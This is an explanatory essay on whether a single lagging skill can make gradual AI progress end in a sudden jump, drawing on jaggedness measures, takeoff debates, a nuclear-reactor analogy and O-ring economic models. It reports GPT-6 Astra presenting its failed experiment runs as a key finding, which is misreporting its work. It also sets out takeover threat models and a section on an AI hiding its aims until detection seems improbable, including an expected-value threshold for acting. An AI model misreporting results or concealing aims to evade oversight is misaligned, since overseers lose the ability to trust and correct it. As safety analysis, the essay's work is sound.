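# Can one missing skill make gradual AI progress end in a sudden jump?

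## What the argument says and the words it needs

Artificial intelligence systems improve unevenly. In 2026, large models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do some intellectual work better than any person but fail at other things that an adult does easily. Researchers call this jaggedness. One argument in AI safety starts from it. If a dangerous feat needs several skills and one of them lags, the others may pass human level long before the last one is good enough. A system would then suddenly become able to perform the feat, even though no single skill had improved suddenly.

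Mathematics and everyday vision show how wide the gaps between AI's skills are. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the most famous problem in mathematics. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier, tested people and 25 models on 522 questions about pictures and short videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone stops running after a bus. People answered 93.1 percent correctly, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6 percent correctly. Faulty logic caused only 5 percent of the models' failures, and nearly all the rest came from misreading what the image showed or missing what it implied. In July, *An Exam for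 Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap between people and models on tasks that require looking back at an image many times, such as following a tangled rope to its end. Three people averaged 96.1 percent, while GPT-5.5, an older model, scored 10.6 percent.

Results from office work are less clear-cut. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own staff's week and marked them by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that limited the length of the tested models' output so severely that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable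 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that two newer models also fell short. Ethan Mollick, the professor of entrepreneurship who coined "jagged frontier" with co-authors in 2023, now thinks the gaps are mainly in taste and judgment. His example in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) is a website for teaching poetry that Claude Fable 5.2 built for him. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the model did not notice the problem until he pointed it out.

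Jaggedness is always relative to a baseline. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose measuring it against human performance. For each task, they take the model's score x, the human average μ and the human standard deviation σ, and compute z = (x − μ) / σ, with a cap on extreme values. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these z-scores across tasks. A model that beats people by the same number of standard deviations on every task has an index of zero.

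The worked example covers only two tests and is meant to illustrate the method. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above the average in mathematics and 0.47 above it in puzzles. By the time the weaker skill passed the human average, the stronger one was already more than two standard deviations above it. The argument about sudden danger extends this pattern to skills that matter more than visual puzzles.

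### The argument in steps

1. A dangerous feat needs several different skills.
2. AI systems improve at these skills at different rates.
3. The feat is impossible until every one of the skills is good enough.
4. Therefore, when the last skill matures, the others may be far above human level, and the first system that can perform the feat at all may perform it far better than a person could.

The lagging skill is the weakest skill that the feat requires, and so the last to become good enough. The overhang is how far the other required skills are already ahead of it. The longer the lagging skill takes, the more time the others have to improve, so a delay that looks reassuring can enlarge the overhang.

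It is fairly uncontroversial that dangerous feats need several skills. Morris and colleagues note that planning a biological attack or carrying out a complex computer intrusion requires reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge. There are also good reasons to expect these skills to improve at different rates, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, lists several in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. Developers can train a model intensively wherever a computer can check the answer, which is why models have improved so quickly at mathematics and programming. Nobody has a comparable signal for business strategy, where results may take years. Some work also depends on unwritten knowledge, or takes place among people trying to make the system fail.

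The argument depends mainly on the requirement that *every* skill be good enough. This requirement is a gate, meaning there is no result at all until each skill passes a set level. If a half-developed skill yields half a result, AI achieves the feat gradually, and the argument no longer gives a reason to expect a sudden jump.

An early written version of the argument dates from 2018. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts announced a collection of reasons to expect a sudden AI takeover. The collection, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. Under the heading "Uneven skills", it states that a system needs some minimal ability in every skill involved in a task before it can replace a person,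 and that by then it should be well above human level in some of them. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for the road in all circumstances, they might be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety might jump when such cars become common.

In this example, the ability to detect bicycles can improve gradually on test tracks for years, without any jump, while caution keeps the cars away from the public. The sudden change appears only on the roads, where the ability had no effect before. AI Impacts applied the same reasoning to AGI, but judged that the argument had been successfully countered unless further evidence turned up.

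A more recent essay on the forum LessWrong, *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, applies the idea to takeover by an AI system. The relevant skills are copying itself out of its developer's control, designing viruses, persuading people and doing AI research. If automated AI research took much longer than expected, researchers would gain time to study machine persuasion on its own. But persuasion would also keep improving, and would be highly developed by the time automated research, the "last puzzle piece", arrived.

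The same essay argues that these skills all depend on general intelligence and will plausibly arrive close together. That is hard to reconcile with a large overhang, since skills that improve together leave little gap between the first and the last. The essay answers that both patterns are dangerous. If the skills arrive close together, there is little time to react, and if one arrives late, the others will already be strong. But these are separate arguments, only the second of which depends on jaggedness, and evidence for one does little to support the other.

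*Missing gear for intelligence*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, describes a related idea, the "missing gear", as the claim that a small final piece can produce a discontinuity. It contrasts this with a "secret sauce", a great conceptual breakthrough. The lagging-skill argument needs only an ordinary skill that slowly improves past its gate, not a new piece or a breakthrough.

### A harmless case: slide decks

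Mollick describes a small event of this kind in *The Shape of AI*, an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing. For more than a year, language models had been able to do the intellectually demanding part of making a presentation: reading a long document, picking out its main points and organising them. Making the slides was harder for them. AI companies had their models write code that assembled a PowerPoint file piece by piece. When Mollick gave one of his books to Claude, the resulting deck was competent but limited in design.

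In late 2025 Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that could draw legible text and coherent layouts. Google's NotebookLM combined it with the language model Gemini and drew every slide as a single picture, which earlier image generators were not good enough to do. Mollick could now ask for dense, well-sourced decks in a hand-drawn or 1980s punk style. The AI could already summarise this well, and better image generation let it present the summaries as slides.

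The case fits the argument's outline, with image quality as the lagging skill and analysis as the overhang. But the lagging skill was less of a barrier than the argument requires. Decks made from code already existed and had been getting better, so the new method replaced dull decks rather than filling a complete gap. It also left work for people, because the pictures had flaws and users could not edit them.

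Mollick calls such an obstacle a "reverse salient", a term he takes from the historian Thomas Hughes. Hughes studied the building of electrical networks between 1880 and 1930 and saw that progress often stalled on one technical or social problem that held back the entire system. The term also conveys that a visible obstacle attracts effort. Mollick's example is mathematics, a known weakness of language models that improved rapidly once AI companies concentrated on it. He expects the same elsewhere, with "lurches" as one bottleneck after another gives way. Concentrated effort shortens the time in which an overhang can build up, but it also makes the end of the delay more abrupt and its timing harder to predict from past trends.

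### Jumps, fast rises and surprises

Whether such a jump counts as a discontinuity depends on the definition. AI Impacts uses the word for a single advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend, and gives the size of the discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a measure has been rising by 50 points a year and one advance adds 250, the discontinuity is five years. Chess programs had one of a little over five years in 2007. Calculating the size takes some judgment about how to extend the old trend.

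AI Impacts excludes cases in which a measure rises above zero for the first time. For example, the number of scooters of a given brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which would count as infinitely many years of progress and is therefore uninformative. The exclusion matters here because, when a missing skill acts as a gate, every first success is a step from zero to one. Claiming more than that requires a broader measure with a historical record. For driving, we could use accidents involving bicycles. For an attack by an AI system, one candidate is the share of the necessary steps that the system completes without help. There is no such record for slide decks, so nobody can say how many years of progress Mollick's lurch represented.

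AI progress can be very fast without any jump. People most often confuse speed with discontinuity when they discuss takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The French AI safety centre CeSIA separates a takeoff's speed from its continuity. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the difference by comparing a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson to the side of Mount Everest, which is steep but continuous. In that forecast, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

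Chess also shows a fast rise. The LessWrong essay repeats an observation by Andy Jones of Anthropic that programs gained a steady 50 points a year on the Elo scale of playing strength, yet a grandmaster who expected to win 90 percent of games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90 percent ten years later. The Elo formula gives a player who is d points stronger an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A score of 90 percent corresponds to a lead of about 380 points, so the full reversal takes some 760 points, or about fifteen years at 50 points a year. That is slower than the anecdote suggests but still quick for such a large reversal, and it requires no jump in the programs' strength.

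Finally, surprise depends on what observers expected. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. An error of nine years shows that they had misjudged what AI could do, but it doesn't by itself show whether mathematical ability had departed from its trend. The proof of one particular conjecture is again a step from zero to one.

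The distinction matters for safety because developers learn from weaker versions. When someone finds a way around a language model's safeguards, its developer can fix the fault in the next release. But if a system lacks one skill essential to a feat, developers can't learn from its attempts at the whole feat, because it can't make any. They can study its other skills separately, but the first attempt that shows how the skills work together may also be the first that can succeed, and therefore the first that defences have to withstand.

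This also affects how evaluators should interpret a weak skill. Morris and colleagues argue that a very jagged system may depend on people to do what it can't, and so pose less risk of escaping control. They suggest watching for improvement in its weakest skills. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, warns against judging a system by its worst performance alone, because if jaggedness is high, its average and best skills will be far beyond people's by the time its worst skill matches theirs. The two positions are compatible, since a missing skill can reduce risk until the system gains it and still be a poor guide to how capable the system will be then.

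The main reply is that the lagging skill also improves gradually, so systems that are almost good enough come first, and their partial successes and failures provide warning. In the meantime, people, tools and weaker systems make up for the missing skill, so the stronger skills begin to affect the world well before the last one is good enough.

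## How gradual gains in separate skills combine into a gradual or a sudden result

Gradual progress in the lagging skill leads to a gradual result only if the skills combine in certain ways. A translator who is poor at legal language can still translate most letters well, but a pilot who doesn't know how to land can't safely complete any flight.

For example, suppose a feat requires four skills, each measured on a scale where human level is 1. In year 0, an AI system is at 1 in three of them and at 1/16 in the fourth. All four grow steadily, doubling every year, so by year 4 the lagging skill has reached 1 and the others have reached 16.

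The system's output, meaning its performance at the whole feat, depends on the rule that combines the four skill levels. Under the minimum rule, output equals the level of the weakest skill. Under the geometric mean, output is the fourth root of the product of the four levels, so strengths partly make up for a weakness. Under a gate, output is zero until the lagging skill reaches 1, then equals the level of the other three.

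| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three stronger skills | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Lagging skill | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Output, minimum | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Output, geometric mean | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Output, gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

Only the gate turns smooth growth in the skills into a jump in output. Under the minimum and the geometric mean, doubling every skill doubles the output, so output doubles every year, just as the skills do. These two rules differ only in the level of output. In year 4, the system is at human level under the minimum and at eight times human level under the geometric mean.

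People can already perform many of these feats, so we could instead track the best that any person or machine can do. With a gate, the jump remains, because this measure stays at 1 for years 0 to 3 and then rises to 16 in year 4. With the geometric mean, it is 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 in years 0 to 4.

A lagging skill that sharply reduces output without blocking it entirely has a similar effect in practice. Suppose output is the level of the stronger skills multiplied by the fourth power of the lagging skill's level, which is roughly how a task behaves when many steps must all succeed. From year 0 to year 4, output is then 1/65,536, 1/2,048, 1/64, 1/2 and 16 times human level. It grows by a factor of 32 every year, so it stays on trend and has no discontinuity. But the system goes from less than 2 percent of human level in year 2 to sixteen times human level in year 4.

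### How far strengths can offset a weakness

The minimum and the geometric mean both belong to the family of generalised means, which Fourati (2025) uses in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* to measure how close a system is to AGI. For n skills with scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p). Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p approaches −∞. Lowering p reduces how much a strong skill can offset a weak one.

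Fourati applied the formula to published scores for ten mental abilities of GPT-5, a model from 2025. GPT-5 scored 58 percent by the ordinary average, 16 percent by the geometric mean and 0 by the harmonic mean. The last two are low because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. The geometric mean is above zero only because Fourati replaces that zero with a tiny positive number.

Fourati then simulated a model whose memory score rises from 0 to 30 percent while the other nine scores stay the same. The ordinary average gains only 3 points. By the same formula, the geometric mean climbs from 16 to about 55 percent. Most of that gain comes at the very beginning, because a memory score of 1 percent is enough to raise the mean to about 40 percent. The earliest progress in a missing skill therefore raises the geometric mean the most, and observers would notice it, whereas under a gate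 early progress has no visible effect.

We can't tell from these figures which rule applies to a real feat, because Fourati chose the rules rather than inferring them from what GPT-5 could do. Fourati offers one outside check, which is that versions of GPT-5 scored 10 to 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. GPT-5's score averaged over the range of rules is 24 percent, which is closer to those results than 58 percent is. This is weak support, because the same percentage can mean different things on different tests.

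### What an overhang can and cannot do

Output can also jump because the lagging skill itself jumps. Suppose that skill stays at 1/8 from year 1 through year 3, then rises to 16 in year 4 because researchers find a new method. The other three skills double as before, from 8 to 16 that year. Under the minimum rule, output rises from 1/8 to 16, a 128-fold increase that would take seven years at one doubling per year.

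The overhang determines how much such a leap can raise the whole system's output. If the lagging skill had leapt to 1,000, output would still have stopped at 16, because the other skills would then have been the weakest. If the others had been at 2, output would have stopped at 2, and if they too had been at 1/8, it would not have risen at all.

So an overhang limits the size of a jump but does not cause one. The same is true of a gate. If the lagging skill had passed the gate in year 2, output would have gone from 0 to 4, and waiting two more years raises the figure to 16. AI Impacts comes to a similar conclusion about copying. It says copying can amplify an existing discontinuity but finds it hard to see how copying could introduce one. A developer with one AGI can cheaply run a great many copies, but the same is true of any audio player, and a new audio player normally replaces one that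 was only slightly worse.

The lagging-skill argument therefore needs either a gate or a leap in the lagging skill. A short forum post, *Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff*, assumes both. It argues that the ability to generalise grows in unpredictable jumps and that takeoff starts at a threshold, so a little more effort could push a system past it. Part of its evidence for the jumps is "grokking", in which a neural network appears to suddenly learn a general rule after long training. A commenter replied that grokking looks sudden mainly because the best-known chart of it has a logarithmic time axis.

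In a written exchange about AI takeoff, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed how likely a leap is in a skill that many companies are trying to improve. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects individual projects to make sudden gains all the time, but not the best systems in a field, because their developers have already made the easy improvements. Skills are easier to improve when people have spent little on them. He uses this to explain AI's rapid progress at the board game Go, where a large laboratory took over from individual programmers. Even then, he says, the jump was worth only a few years of progress.

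On this reasoning, a leap is most likely in a skill that developers have neglected and less likely in a well-known bottleneck with a large budget. This assumes that budgets grow steadily. Christiano accepts that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

### When a job averages out its skills

In *The shape of AGI*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) gives a reason to expect smooth results even if individual skills improve abruptly. He plots five skills against computing power, each as an S-shaped curve that rises steeply at a random point. Their average rises much more slowly than any single curve. He argues that because a real job consists of many tasks, the sudden gains average out in overall performance.

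Whether gradual gains in separate skills produce a gradual or a sudden result depends on whether each skill is useful without the others. Suppose a job has five parts of equal value and AI masters one part each year. If each part is useful by itself, progress can be averaged across the parts, and AI does 20 percent of the job in the first year, then 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent. If the parts are useless unless all five are present, the same progress produces nothing useful until the fifth year, when AI can do the whole job.

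Averaging suits work such as translation, where the other parts keep their value if one fails. Barak cites the rapid growth of translation services in which a computer writes the first draft and a person corrects it. Averaging is also reasonable for the output of a whole economy, which is the sum of a vast number of separate tasks. But it smooths progress only if the skills mature at different times. If a single advance in general ability lifts all five curves at once, their average rises as steeply as they do.

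Barak's other example, self-driving cars, fits his cartoon less well, because a car that handles 99 percent of situations doesn't provide 99 percent of a driverless taxi service. He notes that it can take a long time to get from a system that handles 90 or even 99 percent of cases to one that people trust without supervision. He expects many jobs to have a similarly long gap between a demonstration and wide use, and adds that the transition need not be smooth. Such a gap leaves time for an overhang to grow.

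A lagging skill also sometimes makes no difference. Coey points out that a system's best performance matters most if one success is enough. For example, a correct proof settles a mathematical question even if its author reads pictures badly. The worst performance matters more if a single failure could be catastrophic.

Dangerous feats probably include some that can partly succeed and some that are all-or-nothing. A computer intrusion that gets only halfway may still expose private data. But an AI system that tries to escape its developer's control and passes every barrier except the last is still under control. The choice between the average and the gate therefore depends on the particular feat and what partial success at it would achieve, and can't be made for "danger" in general.

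### Payoff thresholds

AI Impacts discusses gates under the name "payoff thresholds", where steady technical progress can produce a sudden change in something people care about. Boats may improve a little every year until one can reach the next island for the first time. The ability to make money, or to take over the world, might depend on AI skills in the same way.

The reply is that a valuable threshold attracts spending. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel at just over 500 metres per second, while other gains in speed help only slightly. Existing guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second. A gun that passed the threshold would sell for a hundred times as much, so manufacturers are willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much on producing it, and they cross the threshold early. Buyers then get a far better gun at a far higher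 price, so value for money does not jump much.

AI Impacts says it does not know how well evidence supports this theory. The one supporting case it gives is nuclear weapons, which brought a sudden jump in explosive power per unit of weight but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

The reply is only partly reassuring, as the same case shows. AI Impacts accepts that the speed of the gun itself may jump, and that only the value for money stays smooth. For safety, the technical ability matters more than its price, because a city's defences have to withstand the explosion however much the bomb cost.

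Early spending on the lagging skill can still help by making the jump smaller. In the worked example, if developers spend enough to bring that skill through the gate in year 2 instead of year 4, output jumps from 0 to 4, a quarter of the jump in year 4. AI companies do concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back, as One Useful Thing describes. But money spent on the three stronger skills makes the jump larger.

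The gun manufacturers also know where the threshold is and want to cross it. AI developers are trying to sell programming, planning and persuasion, not the ability to take over the world, and each of these skills is worth improving for its own sake. Developers can't tell from the market at what point the combination becomes dangerous, so nobody has a commercial reason to reach that point early, while the skills are still weak.

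A second reply from AI Impacts applies to any technology that seems to begin at a high level. If the new ability is important, people have usually been pursuing the same end by other means, and their progress already shows up on some broader measure. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, so flying machines "started high" in breadth, but nobody cared about breadth. This argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will go from no economic value to an enormous amount in one step. It is less convincing for feats that people have rarely attempted, which may have no broader measure with a long record.

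One possible gate, specific to AI, is the point at which machines become slightly better than people. In a competition, being just ahead may be worth far more than being just behind. AI Impacts answers that people differ widely in ability, so there is no single human level to pass. Whether machines or people are better also depends on the task, and an employer can often give each task to whichever does it better.

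Laws and institutions create barriers that are easier to observe than a missing skill. Yudkowsky argues that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would make little difference, because approval takes most of the time. Christiano agrees that rules could produce a jump. He thinks a very abrupt takeoff is likely if people won't or can't use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing. By then, the unused ability could be large. But unlike with a missing skill, people can study the ability while the barrier is in place, and they decide when to lift it, possibly in stages.

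### The comparison with a chain reaction

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a threshold comes from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Yudkowsky compares a factor of 0.999, at which the reaction dies out, with one of 1.001, which is 0.2 percent higher and makes the reaction grow without limit. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons, after 10,000 generations there are practically none left at 0.999 and about 22 million at 1.001.

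Yudkowsky applies this to AI systems that improve AI systems. If each round of improvement makes the next one smaller, progress gradually stops, and if it makes the next one larger, progress keeps accelerating. Christiano had written that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky answers that this may be true and still give almost no warning, because the two could be a month or even an hour apart. He says that an almost-critical pile of uranium did exist before the first critical one, but only an hour before.

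A lagging skill could keep k below 1. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests long-term memory and continual learning (lasting learning from experience, as people do on the job) as candidates. According to the page, the whole system may "click" once developers fix such a deficit.

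The history of the first reactor weakens the comparison, because its neutron readings climbed steeply well before it reached the threshold. Enrico Fermi's team built it in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Below the threshold of k = 1, each stray neutron leads to a chain of 1/(1 − k) neutrons on average, which is 10 neutrons at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Fermi (1952) reports in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* that the team's detector gave 42 counts a minute at layer 15, 470 at layer 36, 4,400 at layer 51 and 12,400 at layer 54.

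The team used these counts to forecast the critical point. It divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the count, which gives a number that falls to zero at the critical point. The number was 390 at layer 15, 149 at layer 36, 70 at layer 45 and 9.5 at layer 54. A straight line through the values for layers 15 and 36 would have put the critical point at layer 49. A line through the values for layers 36 and 45 would have put it at layer 53, and one through those for layers 51 and 54 at layer 56, the correct layer. The early forecasts would have been too early, which is the safer error, and they improved as the pile grew.

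Estimates from theory alone had been less accurate. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height in the most cautious estimates. Without daily measurements, the builders could have passed the threshold by accident. As a precaution, they had put strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into the pile well before that point.

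Crossing the threshold was also slow. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006, and the intensity doubled roughly once a minute. Smyth writes that doubling took about four hours with one control strip a centimetre from the critical position. Growth is slow when k is only just above 1 because a small share of the neutrons emerge late. The Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* records that the reactor was producing about half a watt and Fermi had it shut down after 28 minutes.

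This threshold was real, but it came with a long series of warnings and left plenty of time to react. The example is hard to apply to AI. Fermi's team knew which quantity to track and that its critical value was exactly 1, but according to the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, nobody knows where the thresholds for AI are or how near they may be. The nuclear reaction also grew slowly because some neutrons are naturally released late, and AI development may have nothing that slows growth in the same way.

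In reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano argues that AI will overtake people as the main source of AI progress when it is about as fast as they are, not when it is vastly faster. If AI's contribution grows smoothly, it must at some point equal the human contribution, and progress will still be at a familiar pace then. He estimates that AI will then take about a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact. Later doublings might take six months, then three, and so on. If each took half as long as the one before, the whole series would last only two years. Progress could therefore be extremely fast at the end, but only after a period in which anyone could see it accelerating.

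He adds that a system able to transform itself in a day would have had a predecessor, years earlier, able to do so in a month, so the predecessor would have taken off first. This argument is strong if a weaker system can do the same thing more slowly, but it fails if the weaker system lacks something the process can't run without. The dispute therefore comes back to whether there is such a gate. Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone can measure the speed of AI progress well enough to say when AI is "as fast as" people, and asks what the vertical axis of a graph of that progress would show.

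### Acting only when detection seems impossible

Yudkowsky also describes a gate that depends on incentives rather than skill. Suppose an AI system has aims that its developers would stop it from pursuing if they knew of them. At first it can hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions, and later it can hide all of it. Its ability to hide improves gradually, but its behaviour may change suddenly, because it has reason to do nothing suspicious until it is very confident of escaping notice.

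A small rise in a system's confidence that it will go unnoticed can change its behavior suddenly. Suppose the system estimates its chance of going unnoticed as p, gains G if it succeeds, and loses L if its developers catch it. Acting is worthwhile when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or equivalently when p is greater than L / (G + L). If L is 99 times G, this threshold is 99 percent, so the system goes from behaving perfectly to acting when p rises from 95 to 99.5 percent.

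This is more troubling than a missing skill, because the system could do a great deal but doesn't try. Its good record so far is no evidence of what it would do if its odds were better. Yudkowsky expects many developers to welcome an early system that avoids doing anything they would object to, and to see this as success.

But the argument holds only if the system has such aims in the first place, keeps them through training, estimates its chances accurately and is patient. A system that overrates its ability to hide will act too early and be caught. Different systems will make different errors, so their first attempts should be spread out over time, with the clumsy ones likely to come earliest.

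The gate also depends on the system's beliefs rather than the facts, so developers can make it seem that no one is watching and see what the system does while it is still too weak to cause harm. They can separately measure how well it hides information by instructing it to try. Both methods become less reliable if systems learn to recognise tests, because a system that suspects a test has the same reason to wait as one that expects to be caught.

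## Economic models of work in which one task is left for people

A skill that AI lacks prevents a job from getting done only if nobody else can supply it. When a machine can do most of a job, a person can usually do the rest. If a research project has 100 tasks and AI can do 10 of them, people do the other 90, and when AI can do 30, people do the other 70.

AI Impacts makes this point in reply to the argument from uneven skills. The argument depends on the assumption that a machine must replace a person all at once. AI Impacts thinks this is usually false, because new technology can work alongside people, though less efficiently than a fully integrated system would. For example, driverless cars won't suddenly improve navigation, because human drivers already navigate by computer. The same reply applies to much of the bicycle example. A car that is good at noticing cyclists can warn its driver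 or brake, which can prevent accidents years before the car can drive itself.

AI Impacts also gives an exception. A computer may react far faster than a person and still be unable to drive safely. Its speed can't help a human driver, because as long as a person steers, the car responds at a person's speed. People can easily use a machine's skill when it produces something separate, such as a warning, a route or a finished drawing, but not when the job needs that skill at the same moment as one the machine lacks.

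### O-ring production and splitting the work

Economists have a standard model for jobs that one bad task can ruin, the "O-ring" model, which Michael Kremer published in 1993. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who says the space shuttle Challenger accident partly inspired it. Challenger exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its O-rings, rubber seals between two parts, brittle enough to leak. In the model, output is the quality of every task multiplied together, q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. If a worker does ten tasks at a quality of 0.99 each, output is 0.90. If the quality of one task drops to 0.5, output drops to 0.46.

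Coey uses this model to work out how much jagged AI is worth to an employer. An employer who can't divide a job must give all of it to either a person or AI. One who can divide it cheaply gives each task to whichever does it better. Output is then the product of the task qualities, using the higher of the person's and the AI's quality for each task. Coey calls the investment that makes splitting the work possible "scaffolding".

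Suppose a job has three tasks, and a person's quality is 1 at each. The AI's quality is 4 at two tasks and q at the third. If the employer can split the work, the person does the third task until q passes 1, and output stays at 4 × 4 × 1 = 16 until then. If the employer can't split the work, output is 1 from the person or 16q from the AI, whichever is larger. The last column of the table adds a gate, so that the AI produces nothing by itself until q reaches 1.

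| AI's quality at the third task (q) | Work split | Work not split | Work not split, with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/16 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

When the employer splits the work, output does not change at the moment the AI takes over the last task. The gains came earlier, as the AI's other two skills rose from 1 to 4. Without splitting, output stays flat until q reaches 1/16, when the AI takes over the whole job even though its worst skill is only one-sixteenth of a person's. Output then rises in proportion to q, without a jump.

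Only the last column contains a jump, from 1 to 16. The jump requires both a gate and work that nobody can split. A gate alone does not produce a jump, because a person can do the gated task.

Splitting work between a person and an AI makes the jump smaller even when the split is inefficient. Suppose that passing work back and forth wastes half of the output, so the pair produces 8 instead of 16. When the AI learns the missing skill, output doubles, rather than rising sixteenfold as it would if the work could not be split.

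In Coey's model, splitting is likely to fail when tasks the AI does well are bundled with tasks it does badly. He calls some jobs "messy", meaning that an employer can hand over only bundles of tasks, not single ones. Suppose a job has four tasks, and a person's quality is 1 at all of them, while the AI's is 4 at two and 1/4 at the other two. If one bundle holds both of the AI's strong tasks and the other holds both of its weak ones, the AI takes the strong bundle and output is 16. But if each bundle holds one strong and one weak task, the AI's quality on each bundle is 4 × 1/4 = 1, the same as a person's, so using it adds nothing. The overhang is the same size in both cases, but it has no effect yet in the second.

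Coey doesn't think that messiness is permanent. Today's jobs developed before AI existed, and while AI still has serious weaknesses, employers can earn a lot by redesigning jobs so that it can do the parts it is good at. He adds that splitting jobs costs employers little if the AI passes a task to a person exactly when the person would do it better. The AI would have to identify its own limits, which current systems often fail to do. In Epoch AI's office tests, GPT-6 Astra presented its failed runs as a finding instead of asking for help.

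### Automating several tasks at once

An employer who can split the work may still automate several tasks at once. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add a worker with limited time to the O-ring model. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which changes the value of automating them. They conclude that firms may have to automate several tasks together or not at all, even when machines improve smoothly.

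An invented example shows how this happens. A job has three tasks. The quality of each is three times the share of the day the worker spends on it, and output is the product of the three qualities. If the worker splits the day evenly, each task has quality 1 and output is 1. If a machine does one task at quality m, the worker spends half the day on each of the other two, their quality rises to 1.5, and output is 2.25m. If machines do two tasks at quality m, the worker spends the whole day on the third, its quality rises to 3, and output is 3m².

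If each machine costs 5 units of output, buying just one is worthwhile only when m is above 2.67, but buying two is worthwhile when m is above 1.91. As m rises past 1.91, the firm goes from no machines to two, and its output jumps from 1 to 11. Its profit doesn't jump, because 10 of those 11 units pay for the machines. The guns in AI Impacts' discussion of payoff thresholds follow the same pattern.

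Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that the effort of checking an AI's work can also cause sudden reorganisation. They model a job as a fixed sequence of steps. AI can do several consecutive steps, which they call a chain, and a person checks only the result of the last one. In one of their examples, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the three middle steps, the data scientist checks only the draft report. Adding a step to a chain requires no extra checking, but it makes a mistake somewhere in the chain more likely.

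Suppose a job has four steps, each of which takes a person an hour. The AI works almost instantly and gets each step right with probability p. Checking takes an hour however many steps the AI has done, and if the check finds a mistake, the AI starts again. A chain of k steps done by the AI therefore takes 1/pᵏ hours of checking on average. Using AI for a single step never saves time. When p passes 69 percent, using it for a chain of three steps starts to save time, and when p passes 72 percent, the AI takes the fourth step as well. The AI's share of the steps goes from none to all while p rises by about three percentage points, but the total working time falls only from 4 hours to 3.6. It reaches 1.5 hours when p is 90 percent.

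If a firm picks the cheapest of several arrangements, and the cost of each falls smoothly, then the firm's cost also falls smoothly, though it may switch abruptly from one arrangement to another. Demirer and colleagues therefore predict sudden changes in who does which work, and in wages, after periods in which better AI seems to make little difference.

In these models, AI may take over a step that a person still does better, because keeping the person there would break the chain of AI steps and require another check. This makes a jump at the end less likely, since people have already left by then. But it also means nobody checks the steps inside the chain. If one of them matters for safety, human oversight of it can disappear from one month to the next.

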